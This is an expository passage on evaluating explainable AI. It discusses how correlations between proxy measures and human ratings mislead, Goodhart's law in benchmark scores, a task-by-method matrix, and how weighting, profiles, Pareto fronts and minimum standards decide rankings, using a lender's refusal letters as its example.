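Correlations also depend on the models in the sample. For the applicant with all three marks, sufficiency and comprehensiveness ranked the lender's three possible reasons in opposite orders. If we reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better on both measures, their correlation is −0.98. For the same applicant under the points system, the correlation is exactly 1. A researcher who studied only points systems would conclude that the two measures were interchangeable.

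A weak correlation can be misleading too, because measurement error reduces it. A standard formula in psychology is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning the share of the variation in each that is not error. If two tests measured exactly the same thing but had reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their scores would have a correlation of only 0.45. Most of the correlations that Schuff and colleagues found between proxy scores and human ratings were below 0.5, so error may explain part of the gap.

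The three factors account for only about 15% of the variance in complexity, but this doesn't mean that complexity is unrelated to the other qualities. Domnich and colleagues' complexity scale ran from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as ideal, and satisfied people tended to choose ratings near 0. An ordinary correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so dissatisfaction at the two ends would cancel out.

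Changing one thing at a time is a better way to show that two aims are distinct. Schuff and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which someone keeps an explanation but replaces the model with one that decides differently. The explanation is as plausible as before but no longer faithful. Plausibility and fidelity are therefore different properties, even if they correlate perfectly in some collection of explanations.

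A strong correlation can still be useful, since it lets an easy test stand in for one that is harder to run. But the correlation may weaken once developers optimise for the easier test. Schuff and colleagues followed HotpotQA's ranking score through successive 12-month periods and found that its correlation with human ratings fell from moderately positive to low or negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Each period included few systems, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

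### A matrix of tasks and methods

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed discovering the dimensions of interpretability from results on real tasks. Their matrix has a row for each task, such as diagnosing pneumonia, and a column for each explanation method. Each cell records how well people did that task with that method. A program would then look for a few hidden dimensions that reproduce the table:

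performance on task i with method j ≈ a_i1 b_1j + a_i2 b_2j + …

Each a measures how much the task depends on a dimension, and each b measures how much of that dimension the method supplies. Film recommendation services use the same technique to predict what a viewer will like. With a full enough matrix, a hospital could predict which methods would suit a new task before testing any of them.

The dimensions might include the differences in cognitive chunks, time and expertise described earlier. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that tasks may differ in whether people need to understand the whole model or one decision, and in which part of the problem the designers failed to specify. Methods may also differ in how they convey uncertainty.

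If there were only one dimension, and every task benefited from more of it, the methods would rank in the same order on every task. In Colin and colleagues' table of usefulness, a small version of the matrix, the order changes. Grad-CAM improved accuracy by 34% on huskies and Saliency by 6%, but on leaves Grad-CAM improved it by 10% and Saliency by 13%. This suggests more than one dimension, but not conclusively, because the researchers tested each method against no map rather than against the other methods, and the results on leaves are so close that chance could have reversed them.

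Cost is the main obstacle to filling the matrix. Colin and colleagues paid about $50 to test one method on one task with lay people. At that price, 20 tasks and 30 methods would cost $30,000, which a research group could afford. But Doshi-Velez and Kim want every cell to come from a real application, often with doctors or lawyers as participants, which would cost far more. The finished matrix would also describe only what helps people perform tasks. It would not reflect a lender's duty to give true reasons unless it included a task in which false reasons did harm.

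### How the weights decide a combined score

Someone who accepts that the aims are distinct might still want to combine their scores into a single total. Suppose explanation A scores 0.9 for readability and 0.5 for fidelity, while explanation B scores 0.5 for readability and 0.8 for fidelity.

| Weight on readability | Weight on fidelity | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

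A ranks above B with equal weights and below it with the others. The order changes at a readability weight of 3/7 (about 0.43). The test results give no reason to prefer a weight above or below this value, so the ranking depends on the judgement of whoever sets the weights.

Rescaling changes the effective weights even when the stated weights stay the same. Suppose all the explanations in a comparison have a fidelity between 0.5 and 0.8, and an evaluator stretches this range to 0–1. A now scores 0 for fidelity and B scores 1. With equal weights and unchanged readability scores, the totals are 0.45 for A and 0.75 for B, so B wins. An average also lets one aim compensate for another, so a perfectly readable letter with no fidelity would score 0.5.

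Schuff and colleagues found similar reversals when they ranked the HotpotQA systems in several ways. S2G-large was the fourth-best real system on the official score and third in usability ratings, but last on a measure of whether the supporting sentences contained the answer. An artificial system that always gave the reference answers and supporting sentences came first on every proxy ranking, but seven real systems received higher usability ratings.

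One could try asking the people who use explanations for the weights. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 lay people with investment experience to rate, from 1 to 5, how important 12 criteria were for different uses of an AI system. These are three of the criteria, with the two groups' ratings combined.

| Criterion | Learning what the system can do | Supporting a decision | Auditing |
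|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |

Priorities change with the use. Auditors need a fuller and more accurate account, while newcomers can accept a somewhat less accurate one if they can follow it. But these ratings don't translate directly into weights. If we weight readability and fidelity in proportion to the auditing scores for comprehensibility and faithfulness, readability gets 0.44 and A narrowly wins, by 0.674 to 0.669. Few auditors would choose A, because it is the less faithful explanation. People rated how much each criterion mattered, but nobody asked them how much fidelity they would give up for a given gain in readability, which is what a weight expresses.

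### Profiles, minimum standards and tests chosen by use

An evaluator can avoid weighting the aims by publishing a *profile*, with a separate score for each aim. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) groups the formal measures of explanations under seven aims, including brevity, plausibility, fidelity and coverage. Some measures serve more than one aim, so two scores in a profile may partly measure the same thing. Readers would need to know which test produced each score to avoid counting the overlap twice.

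Schuff and colleagues rank profiles with *Pareto fronts*. An explanation is on the first front if no other is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. A and B would share first place, since each beats the other on some score. This method is fair but may not help anyone choose. When they ranked 15 systems by human ratings, eight shared first place, including an artificial one that gave random answers with the right supporting sentences. The more scores a profile contains, the more systems reach the first front, and a developer can get a system there by improving just one score.

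Minimum standards rule out such cases. If an explanation must have a fidelity of at least 0.7, B passes and A fails, however readable A is. The evaluator can then choose the most readable explanation that passes. Adverse action notices already work somewhat like this, because American law doesn't let a lender make up for a false reason by writing clearly. But a minimum of 0.7 fails an explanation that scores 0.69 and passes one that scores 0.71, which is hard to defend when the measure is unreliable. Someone also still has to justify the choice of minimum.

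Accountability is also better judged by minimum standards than by an average. If a lender publishes its rule, answers questions and keeps good records but faces no consequences for a wrongful refusal, a higher score for its records can't make up for that. Testing the letters can't detect such a gap either, because two lenders could use the same model and send identical letters even if only one had a person with the authority to overturn a refusal.

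In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a 2025 seminar whose participants wanted to choose tests according to how people would use an explanation. One speaker had found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, too many to test them all. The participants recommended checking fidelity and stability before running user studies, so that people don't evaluate explanations that misdescribe the model. For auditing, they would then test the auditor's understanding, the auditor's trust in the system, and how many cases the explanations cover. Trust is an odd choice, since a good audit may give the auditor reasons for distrust.

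Tests of whether explanations help people improve a model would be different. In the seminar's medical example, experts work with or without explanations to correct a program that classifies tumours in images. The researchers then retrain the program on the corrections and check whether it has become more accurate.

In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) consider a single formula for evaluation unlikely. They would test the parts of an explanation system separately, such as the algorithm that produces the reasons and the screen or letter that presents them, and then test the whole in use. Separate tests can locate a fault that a combined score hides. If the lender's algorithm picks the right reasons but applicants misread the letter, the lender should rewrite the letter.

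They also hope to save effort by reusing earlier results. They suggest, for instance, that explanations of what would have to change need only formal checks, because researchers have already tested this type thoroughly with people. That goes too far, because a type of explanation that works for one purpose can fail for another. Domnich and colleagues cite one experiment in which such explanations raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions, and another in which they improved understanding but did not reliably raise confidence or trust. The lender would therefore have to test its letters with applicants for their intended purpose.
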